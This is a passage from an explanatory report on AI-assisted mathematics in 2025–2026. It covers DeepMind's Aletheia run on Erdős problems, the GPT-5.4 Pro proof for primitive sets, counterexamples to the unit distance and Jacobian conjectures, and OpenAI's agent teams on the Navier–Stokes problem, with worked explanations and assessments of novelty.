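### Google DeepMind's run over 700 problems

The hobbyists mostly reported their successes, which makes it hard to judge how often their method works. Feng and colleagues also counted the failures. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, they ran Aletheia, a research agent based on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then marked as open. Aletheia checks its own answers in ordinary language, and it rejected all but 212. Mathematicians then read those 212, classified 12 as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

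| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a version of the question that Erdős had not intended | 50 |
| Published solution identified | 5 |
| Correct argument, but people later found a solution in the literature | 3 |
| Apparently new solution to all or part of the problem | 5 |

More than two-thirds of the answers that passed Aletheia's check were therefore wrong. *From Solvers to Research* cautions against treating the 13 useful answers out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because some of the 13 were papers that Aletheia found and some of the 700 problems were not really open.

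The team spent longer finding out whether each problem had already been solved, and whether Aletheia's solution answered the intended question, than checking the mathematics. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly proved a nontrivial statement, but outside experts said that Erdős's own wording was wrong. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five during this work, and Quanta Magazine later put it at four.

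Even when Aletheia's reasoning logs show no sign of copying, the model may have seen a solution during training. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism".

Their experts thought that none of the five new solutions deserved a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. They thought most highly of the solution to problem 1051, which asks whether certain infinite sums must be irrational. The solution used a classical method but did not appear to come directly from any earlier proof. Mathematicians working with Aletheia and Deep Think later generalized it in a research paper.

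### Problem 1196: primitive sets

A primitive set is a set of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The primes are one example, and {2, 5, 9, 21} is another. Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) for every member *a*, where log is the natural logarithm. The total for {2, 5, 9, 21} is about 0.91. In 2022, Jared Lichtman proved that the primes have the highest total of any primitive set, about 1.637.

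Sets of large numbers have lower totals. In the 1960s, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a set is at least *x*, the total can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as *x* grows. No limit below 1 would work, because the set of all products of exactly *k* primes has a total close to 1 when *k* is large. Lichtman had tried to prove the conjecture but could only prove a limit of about 1.399.

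Price knew none of this history when he gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro on 13 April 2026. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he used a single prompt. The model returned a proof after about 80 minutes. Barreto recognized its importance and alerted experts.

#### The proof

*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives several versions of the argument. In one, fluid flows from each number to its divisors. Every number *n* above 1 sends out a total of 1/(*n* log *n*), the same amount it would add to a primitive set's sum.

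For each prime power *q* that divides *n*, a share of this fluid goes to *n*/*q*. If *q* is a power of the prime *p*, the share is log *p*/log *n*. For example, the prime powers that divide 12 are 2, 4 and 3, so 28% of the fluid at 12 goes to 6, 28% to 3 and 44% to 4. The shares add up to 100% because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The von Mangoldt function Λ(*q*) equals log *p* when *q* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise.

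The proof then has four steps:

1. **Each number receives almost exactly as much as it sends out.** The number *n* receives fluid from its multiples *nq*. The total is 1/*n* times the sum of Λ(*q*)/(*q* log²(*nq*)) over all *q*. By a theorem of Franz Mertens, the sum of Λ(*q*)/*q* up to *y* is about log *y*. The sum is therefore close to the integral of 1/*t*² from log *n* to infinity, which is 1/log *n*. So *n* receives about 1/(*n* log *n*). The errors for all numbers from *x* upwards add up to at most a constant divided by log *x*.
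2. **The fluid entering a certain region is at least the total for the primitive set.** Let *A* be a primitive set whose members are all at least *x*. Let *D* contain the members of *A* and all their divisors that are at least *x*. A member *a* cannot receive fluid from another number in *D*. That number would be a multiple of *a* and would divide some member *b*, so *a* would divide *b*. All the fluid reaching members of *A* therefore comes from outside *D*, and it amounts to the total for *A*, apart from the errors in step 1.
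3. **The fluid leaving the region is at most about 1.** Fluid can leave *D* only by reaching a number below *x*, because every divisor that is at least *x* is also in *D*. Each number *n* below *x* receives about 1/(*n* log *x*) from its multiples that are *x* or more. The sum of 1/*n* for all *n* below *x* is about log *x*, so together they receive about 1.
4. **The two amounts must nearly match.** By step 1, almost no fluid can appear or disappear inside *D*. The total for *A* is therefore at most 1 plus a constant divided by log *x*, which proves the conjecture.

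#### Why specialists had missed it

Since Erdős's first paper on primitive sets in 1935, most arguments had relied on each number's largest prime factor. In terms of the flow, all of 12's fluid would go to 4, and all of 4's would go to 2. Tao explains in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), on his blog What's new, that this flow does not fit 1/(*n* log *n*). Correcting for the mismatch gives a limit of about 1.781 instead of 1.

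Lichtman lowered the limit to 1.399 by also taking the second-largest prime factor into account. In the forum discussion of Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, he wrote that he had long thought of including the third, fourth and later prime factors, but that this led to a complicated optimization problem with more and more dimensions. The new flow avoids that problem by using all the prime factors at once.

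The proof differs from earlier work in its choice of random walk. Its flow can also be described as a random walk from a number down through its divisors, so the use of probability theory is not really the difference, although Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) contrasts the proof with earlier work on that basis. That the values of Λ add up to log *n* is basic number theory, and combinatorialists had used random chains on similar problems for decades. Tao told Scientific American that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

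The model's published reasoning summary does not show how it made the right choice. A forum participant said that the summary never mentions the von Mangoldt function and that the model began looking for counterexamples partway through. The participant wondered whether the proof was a lucky success among thousands of unreported attempts, and suggested running the model again.

Arb Research supplied ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem, with instructions not to search the internet. Eight produced a claimed proof, and most runs took about an hour. None emphasized the von Mangoldt walk, but nearly all built some kind of random chain of divisors. Repeated success by related methods is unlikely to be luck, though a claimed proof may still contain errors.

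#### What people added

Lichtman called the argument worthy of "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs. He also told Scientific American that the model's raw output was quite poor and that it took an expert to understand it. He and Tao shortened the proof, and Math Inc.'s AI system Gauss formalized a version in Lean.

Alexeev and colleagues turned the idea into a general method and applied it to other problems. Another autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved problem 1217, about long chains of numbers in which each divides the next. For a new proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem, people suggested the flow and two of the main inequalities, and the model helped with the rest. The eight authors wrote and checked the final versions of all the proofs. Tao observes that models now find and verify proofs very quickly, but that relating a proof to earlier work and future questions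 still requires slow, expert attention.

### Neglected problems or mathematical ability?

One explanation for these successes is that many Erdős problems were easy but neglected. Feng and colleagues thought that the right expert could easily have settled any of the ones Aletheia solved, and that people may well have found some of the answers years ago without considering them worth publishing. Another is that most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do relatively well. Bloom told Physics World that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a much more abstract subject.

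The hobbyists' success fits this explanation. Bloom was surprised that most new solutions before OpenAI's unit distance result in May 2026 had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, even though several companies had stronger ones. If the main obstacle was that nobody had spent time on these problems, being willing to try hundreds of them would matter more than having the best model.

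Problem 1196 had not been neglected, however. Lichtman, the leading expert on primitive sets, had worked on it himself. Specialists had evidently also taken problem 119 seriously, since a 44-page paper had already proved a result on it. The problem concerns polynomials whose roots lie on a circle, and in July 2026 a one-page argument proved more than that paper had.

The people who solve these problems have also changed their minds about the models. Wouter van Doorn, one of the website's most active contributors, was solving problems without AI in late 2025. By August 2026 he had told Quanta Magazine that the models were clearly better at mathematics than he was, and that AI deserved most of the credit for many of his recent papers. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more.

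Both explanations are partly right, and the balance shifted as the models improved. Up to January 2026, nearly all the successes were old results or modest extensions of known methods. Problem 1196 required a choice that experts had failed to make for decades, though Tao thinks the problem may have been easier than anyone expected.

### The criteria applied to the Erdős problems

The papers found in October 2025 fail the novelty criterion, as do the solutions to problems 281 and 333. The proof for problem 728 recombines existing ideas and stays close to Pomerance's work. The proof for problem 1196 has a much stronger claim to novelty. It combines familiar ingredients that specialists had not thought to combine, and the resulting method applies well beyond the original question.

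Most of these problems are weak evidence that language models can find proofs humans could not, because nobody knows how hard people had tried to solve them. There is good evidence that capable people tried and failed to solve problem 1196, but its proof is short and uses tools they already knew. A number theorist who had discussed the problem with an expert on random chains might have found the same route in an afternoon, so it is hard to argue that the answer was out of human reach.

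The solution to problem 1196 is also the most significant of these results. It led to proofs of other conjectures about primitive sets, and Przemek Chojecki used similar methods with GPT-5.4 to answer problem 858. Tao called the solution to 1196 a nice achievement but said its long-term importance was still uncertain. The solutions to the other problems fall well short of a discovery leap. The solution to 1196 falls just short, because it is novel and, at least within its field, significant, but the case for human-unreachability is weaker.

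## Counterexamples to the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the conjecture in Erdős Problem 90, the unit distance problem. This is one of the best-known problems in geometry, whereas most of the Erdős problems that language models had solved by April were obscure. Two months after the announcement, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old question in algebra. Mathematicians had tried for decades to prove both conjectures.

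### Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A row of *n* points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives more. A 5-by-5 grid with unit spacing has 40, because each of its five rows and five columns contains four neighbouring pairs.

But another distance can be more common. In the same grid, 48 pairs of points are a knight's move apart (two steps in one direction and one in the other), a distance of √5. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √5 turns these into 48 unit distances.

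Larger grids offer better choices of distance. By Pythagoras's theorem, a move of *a* steps across and *b* steps up has length √*m* if *a*² + *b*² = *m*. There are 8 such moves when *m* is 5, 16 when *m* is 5 × 13 = 65, and 32 when *m* is 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105. Each new prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of moves, but it also makes them longer, so the grid has to grow to contain them. With the best choice of primes, Erdős obtained about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) unit distances for some constant *c*. The extra exponent, *c*/log log *n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

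Erdős conjectured in 1946 that, for any fixed positive δ, the number of unit distances among *n* points in the plane is below *n*^(1 + δ) once *n* is large enough. He later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best proved upper bound, a constant times *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984. Terence Tao gives one reason why it is hard to lower in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. If a parabola replaces the unit circle, *n*^(4/3) is the correct order of growth, so a better bound would have to use a property of circles that parabolas lack.

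### Replacing the grid with larger number systems

The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The squared length of a move is (*a* + *bi*)(*a* − *bi*), so finding moves of length √*m* means writing *m* as the product of a Gaussian integer and its mirror image.

For example, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a move of length √65, such as (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* or (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. Each prime doubles the number of moves because either of its two factors can be used.

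OpenAI's model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number systems, called number fields. A system that includes both *i* and √3, for instance, contains numbers of the form *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3, which have four coordinates instead of two. The number of coordinates is the system's degree, *D*. A suitable prime splits into *D* factors that form *D*/2 mirror-image pairs, so a single prime gives 2^(*D*/2) ways to choose one factor from each pair.

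A larger system also has more points, so it is not obviously better. By Tao's rough count, a construction with *t* primes of size about *T* uses about *n* = *T*^(*Dt*/2) points, and each point has about 2^(*Dt*/2) others at the right distance. There are therefore about *n*^(1 + log 2/log *T*) such pairs.

This formula depends only on the size of the primes, not on the degree. Erdős kept the degree at 2 and used more and more primes, so *T* had to grow and the gain in the exponent shrank. The model instead fixed the set of primes and let the degree grow, which keeps the gain from shrinking.

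#### From many dimensions to the plane

The integers of a system of degree *D* form a lattice, a regular arrangement of points, in *D*-dimensional space. The construction projects all the lattice points in a bounded region onto a plane, and no two land in the same place. The model used systems in which a number that has length 1 in one such projection has length 1 in all of them. Adding one of these numbers to a lattice point moves its image in the plane by exactly one unit but moves the point itself only a short way in *D* dimensions, so the point usually stays in the region.

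The main obstacle is that unique factorization can fail in large number systems. A prime may split into ideals, which behave like factors but do not always correspond to numbers. Ideals are grouped into classes, and the quotient of two ideals in the same class does correspond to a number. If the ideal factors can be combined in *N* ways and there are *h* classes, some class contains at least *N*/*h* of the combinations. Dividing each of these by a fixed one of them gives at least *N*/*h* numbers of length 1.

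The proof therefore needs infinitely many number systems in which *h* does not cancel the gain. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of number systems, each containing the one before, in which *h* grows no faster than a fixed number to the power *D*. *N* also grows as a fixed number to the power *D*, and with enough primes it grows faster than *h*. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already shown how to make chosen primes split at every level of such a tower.

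For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) unit distances.

### The model and its reasoning

OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a new general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. Researchers were testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The announcement does not give the prompt, the cost, or the number of other problems in the collection. According to Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to Erdős problems the previous October, verified the proof.

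*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians, reports that the model produced the mathematics in a single attempt and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of the nine, Arul Shankar, examined the model's chain of thought and found that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. It went through ideas from many areas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. It wrote "Number fields deserve a closer look" after noting that the best arrangements might involve number systems of enormous degree.

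### The companion paper

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and shortened it to a few pages. The model's version relied on many primes that split completely. Will Sawin, a co-author, noticed that one such prime is enough if the construction uses high powers of its factors, and the paper's worked example uses the prime 101. The simpler argument gives a δ of about 6 × 10^−38.

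Timothy Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation", and that no earlier AI proof had come close. At first he thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it, because he believed a proof would have required a major new idea.

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For the unit distance counterexample, the first two hints might be to look for a counterexample and to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin proposed a third hint, to let the degree increase while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short. He thinks a much longer list would be needed for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on a related Erdős problem,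 the number of different distances among *n* points.

Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly tried to find a counterexample using number systems of limited degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but calls this "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and takes a long time to explore. Sawin explains that the approach looked unpromising because in any single number system, however large its degree, the natural generalization of Erdős's grid gives the same growth as the original. Someone who tried a few systems would have seen no sign that an infinite sequence could do better.

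The companion paper also contains reservations. Thomas Bloom was very surprised by the result, but less so once he learned that it was a counterexample. He notes that it introduces no new geometric tools, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have introduced some. Melanie Matchett Wood notes that the result does not show how often AI has claimed proofs that turned out to be wrong. She also criticizes the model's paper for not properly citing closely related ideas in the literature. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI accepts part of this assessment, telling Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

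### Larger gains and a simpler construction

Before the end of May, Sawin (2026) proved in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that more than *n*^1.014 unit distances are possible. He sharpened each step of the argument, for example by letting the primes split only partly, which makes suitable towers much easier to build. By early July the best known exponent was about 1.0358. The upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3, so its true value remains very uncertain.

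These gains appear only in enormous sets. Judging by the leading terms alone, *n*^1.0358 overtakes Erdős's grid when *n* has about 100 million digits.

Anthropic's Mythos model then led to a more elementary construction, which adds the square roots of many ordinary primes to the Gaussian integers. It gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log log *n*) unit distances, more than Erdős's construction but fewer than OpenAI's. Tao can easily imagine that people or machines could have found this version first, as a natural modification of the grid, and later improved it with Golod–Shafarevich towers. Alpöge wrote up a similarly elementary one-page disproof of the most precise form of Erdős's conjecture, that the grid's growth rate is the best possible. A Lean project listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, verifies this disproof.

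Letting the degree grow has also helped with other problems. In one, *n* points lie in a square, each with a line through it, and the goal is to determine how far every point can stay from the other points' lines. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) found the exact rate at which this distance must shrink as *n* grows. The paper credits its author with the plan of using number fields of high degree, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro with the decisive idea that made the result exact.

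### Sums and products

The most important consequence so far concerns the sum-product conjecture, another question associated with Erdős. It is about how many different sums and products can be made from two members of a finite set of numbers. Evenly spaced numbers have few sums, and repeated doubling gives few products. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. The conjecture is that a large set cannot have few of both. If the set has *k* members, the larger count should be nearly *k*².

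Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed arbitrarily large sets of real numbers with at most *k*^(2 − *c*) distinct pairwise sums and at most *k*^(2 − *c*) distinct pairwise products, where *k* is the size of the set. A rough calculation gives *c* = 0.00000087, but any fixed positive *c* disproves the conjecture.

The construction uses units, which are integers in a number system whose reciprocals are also integers in that system. The only units among ordinary whole numbers are 1 and −1, but larger systems have many more. For example, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal is √2 − 1. The product of two units is a unit, so a well-chosen collection of units has few different products.

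Bloom and colleagues multiply every unit in such a collection by every lattice point in a small box. Products of units repeat, which keeps the list of products short. The units are also limited in size, so all the sums fit into a somewhat larger box, which keeps the list of sums short. As in the unit distance problem, the degree of the number system has to grow as the set grows.

The four mathematicians came up with nearly all the ideas in the proof, though OpenAI's counterexample prompted them to reconsider number fields of large degree. They also discussed ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggested one short lemma. The original conjecture, which concerns whole numbers, is still open. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) proves that constructions of this type cannot disprove it in any fixed number system, so a counterexample in whole numbers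 would need a different approach.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and produces a new list of the same length, using a polynomial to compute each entry. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point, because no two points there have the same output.

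In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and its inverse sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*). The one-variable case is easy to prove, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line. Stephen Smale included the general question in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century.

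Alpöge's counterexample has three variables, which can be complex numbers:

```
f1 = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f2 = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f3 = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

#### Checking it by hand

Start with the point (0, 0, −1/4). Every term that contains *x* or *y* vanishes, and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0).

At the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2. The three outputs are:

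```
f1 = −13/16 + 9/16         = −1/4
f2 = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8    = 0
f3 = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2        = 0
```

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives (−1/4, 0, 0). Three inputs share one output, so the map has no inverse.

At the origin, the determinant is −2, because only the terms *z* in f1, *y* in f2 and 2*x* in f3 affect the slopes there. Many more terms contribute at other points, but expanding the whole expression, which a computer algebra program can do immediately, shows that they cancel, so the determinant is −2 everywhere.

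In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard says that a Lean check of the Jacobian counterexample already existed when he woke up in London the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently verifies the map in Isabelle, another proof checker.

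#### Where the map comes from

Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that the determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 coefficients that all need to vanish. The map's three degree-seven polynomials have at most 360 coefficients between them, so a blind search was very unlikely to succeed.

Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, which Tao presents in terms of multiplying polynomials. Multiplying a linear polynomial *L* by a quadratic polynomial *Q* gives a cubic. If the cubic has roots 1, 2 and 3, any of them could be the root of *L*, so three different pairs give the same cubic and multiplication has no inverse.

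However, multiplication is reversible near any particular pair *L* and *Q* with no root in common. For example, suppose *L* has root 1 and *Q* has roots 2 and 3. Changing the coefficients of the product slightly moves its roots only slightly, so the root near 1 must still belong to *L*.

The pair (*L*, *Q*) has five coefficients, and two conditions reduce the five dimensions to three. The first sets the resultant of *L* and *Q* to 1, which rules out a common root and prevents them from trading constant factors. The second sets one coefficient of the cubic *LQ* to 1, leaving its other three coefficients as the output. The pairs that satisfy both conditions form a curved set in five-dimensional space. Surprisingly, polynomial formulas convert this set into ordinary three-dimensional space and back. Tao can verify this with coordinates but has no completely satisfying geometric explanation.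 Rewriting the multiplication in the three new coordinates gives Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes.

#### How it was found and what remains open

Alpöge announced the map on X on 19 July. He thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for asking about the conjecture, and Fable for working during the World Cup final. Three days later, no transcript had appeared, according to the forum post *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*. Its author tried to reconstruct a route to the map by having one copy of Fable write hints from the finished answer for another copy to follow. The experiment shows how the model could have reached the map with help, but not whether it actually started from the geometry.

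People extended the result within days. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recounts that Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, and that Speyer explained them three days later using the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao generalized this to every dimension above two, with maps in which a typical output comes from as many inputs as desired. van den Essen, who had published a monograph on the conjecture in 2000, gave another way to find a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

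A three-dimensional counterexample extends to every higher dimension by leaving the additional coordinates unchanged. The two-dimensional case was still open in November, as *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026) notes.

Mathematicians disagreed about the result's importance. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London calls it probably the biggest conjecture that AI has played a significant role in settling. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University considers it much less important than a proof would have been, since it mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials". Mathew told Roytburg that people could check the answer but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao and Speyer provided much of that story in their explanations the same week, which also weakens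 Blumberg's objection.

### Did expert opinion keep people from looking?

Erdős always believed his unit distance conjecture, and Bloom thinks that most people who worked on it were therefore trying to prove it. Gowers had thought about the problem a little and never considered a disproof. According to Bloom, a mathematician would have needed four things to find the counterexample: serious time to spend on the problem, a desire to disprove the conjecture, a belief that number fields could help, and a good knowledge of class field theory. Few people met even two of these conditions.

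Wood draws the strongest conclusion from this. She believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine people who wrote the companion paper could have found a counterexample in about the time those nine spent studying the model's proof. But without that proof, nobody had any reason to assemble such a group. Her estimate is hard to test because all nine had seen the answer. Tsimerman had the right background and looked for a counterexample without finding one, but he did not try for long.

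Belief that the conjecture was true explains less about why a counterexample took so long to find for the Jacobian conjecture than for the unit distance conjecture. Finding a counterexample was an obvious way to settle the Jacobian conjecture, and checking a candidate takes minutes. Roytburg reports that mathematicians had been unable to prove the conjecture or find a reason that it was false. The counterexample also didn't require combining distant specialties, since polynomial multiplication and the resultant are standard algebra. People had not found the particular combination, and they had no gradual score to guide the search, because a nearly constant determinant is not a partial solution.

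A mistaken consensus that a conjecture is true makes a counterexample harder to find, and a model that ignores the consensus has a real advantage. But this obstacle differs from a lack of ability, because a rumour that the conjecture was false might have been enough to remove it. If people missed a result only because of the consensus, that is weak evidence that they could not have found it.

### The criteria applied to the two counterexamples

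The unit distance counterexample uses existing tools in a new way. Nobody had used number systems of unlimited degree to build sets of points with many unit distances, and specialists found the connection surprising. The result is also significant, since Gowers and Tsimerman would have accepted it for a leading journal, and within weeks it inspired the disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

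The unit distance counterexample falls just short of a discovery leap because the case that humans could not have reached it is weak. Nearly everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, according to Noga Alon, but most of that effort went in the wrong direction. Wood's estimate and Gowers's short list of hints both suggest that a few of the right experts could have found the answer with comparable effort.

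The Jacobian counterexample has a stronger claim to being a discovery leap than the unit distance one. The map and the idea behind it were new, and they settled a problem from Smale's list in every dimension except dimension two. Others have already built on the construction, though it is too early to know whether it will matter beyond the conjecture. The evidence of human-unreachability is stronger than for unit distances, because specialists had studied the question for decades and a short formula would have been enough to answer it. The counterexample meets all three criteria and is a discovery leap, although a narrower one than the exact exponent of matrix multiplication.

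## Teams of agents on the Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills problems

In September 2026, OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work together on whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The agents proved that the equations can break down. This question was harder than the unit distance problem, for which a single model had found a counterexample in one attempt. It was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and mathematicians had previously solved only one of them. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of half of another Millennium Prize Problem, on the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory.

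### The Navier–Stokes question

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that cannot be compressed:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + νΔ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as gravity. The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right-hand side is the sum of the forces on it.

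The question is whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, or blowup, in which the speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. The term (*u*·∇)*u* can concentrate motion into smaller and smaller regions, while the viscous term νΔ*u* spreads it out. In two dimensions, viscosity is always enough to prevent blowup. In three dimensions, Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but he did not prove that they stay smooth.

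A singularity has no immediate practical consequences because real fluids consist of molecules and never reach infinite speed, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. A singularity would mean that the equations stop describing the fluid.

The official Navier–Stokes problem lists four statements, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, in unlimited space (A) or in a box whose opposite faces join up (B). In C and D, a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can break down in those same two settings. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, which left open whether a smooth flow can break down with no outside force.

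### A shrinking vortex

The flow in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* starts at rest and reaches unbounded speed at time 1, while its total energy stays bounded. The construction works for every positive viscosity.

Any incompressible flow satisfies the equations if the force is chosen to balance them. The difficulty is finding a flow that blows up while this force stays smooth. Near the singularity the terms in the equations become enormous, so they have to cancel almost exactly.

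The flow has a thin spinning column at its centre. Fluid spirals in towards the column's axis, speeding up like a skater pulling in their arms, and flows out along the axis in both directions. If τ is the time left before the singularity, the column's radius shrinks like τ^(1/2), its length shrinks like τ^(1/2 − *h*), and the fluid's speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. When τ is one millionth, the column is roughly a thousandth of its original width and the fluid in it moves roughly 1,000 times as fast.

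The column's energy is proportional to its volume times its squared speed. The volume shrinks like τ^(3/2 − *h*) and the squared speed grows like τ^(−1 − 2*h*), so the energy falls to zero like τ^(1/2 − 3*h*). The small number *h* also makes the fluid rotate faster than viscosity can spread its motion. In the time viscosity needs to spread motion across the column, the fluid makes a number of turns that grows like τ^(−*h*).

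The column has to join a calmer flow outside it, and the terms do not balance in the ring between them. An outside force strong enough to correct this would become infinite, so the construction instead adds rapid oscillations, called pulses, to the ring. Their average velocity around the ring is zero, but they still carry momentum. Fluid moving outwards spins slightly faster than average, and fluid moving inwards spins slightly slower. Both movements transfer spin outwards, because the outward velocity and the difference from average spin are either both positive or both negative, which makes their product positive.

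A tiny outside force starts each pulse, and the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid amplifies the pulse. The same difference gradually shortens the pulse's wavelength until viscosity damps it out. Two families of pulses together supply the missing momentum around the axis and along it. The pulses become finer as the singularity approaches, and further corrections remove the remaining unbounded errors, leaving a smooth force.

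### The programme of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa

Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the idea of using a force to create a singularity. Since 2013, most researchers had looked for singularities with computer simulations and then tried to prove that the numerical errors did not matter. Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 dissertation used methods that did not require a computer. By 2023, he and Córdoba had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, but only with a rough force that did not satisfy the prize rules.

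Their solutions are an infinite series of layers. Tao (2026) explains that each step adds a small, localized, rapidly varying correction to the existing flow. The slower motion amplifies the correction exponentially until it dominates, and then the next step begins. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of all the forces could be rough, so the remaining problem was to keep it smooth.

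In OpenAI's construction, a larger motion also amplifies smaller ones, but the pulses support an already shrinking vortex and do not replace it. The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the result a milestone but said its strategy was closely related to earlier work by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

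### How 10,000 agents shared the work

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) outlines the run. The agents used an internal model, still in training, that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. On 1 September, OpenAI set them to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few other important questions.

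The agents worked in groups and could message others in their group. Some groups received statements A and B and tried to prove smoothness, while others received C and D and searched for a singularity. Working on both at once avoided a problem that had delayed the unit distance counterexample, which was that most people had tried only to prove the conjecture.

The agents first solved a problem that OpenAI had included as an easier test. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 of them proved that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the prize problems, moved agents to it from the others, and gave them the Euler proof. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

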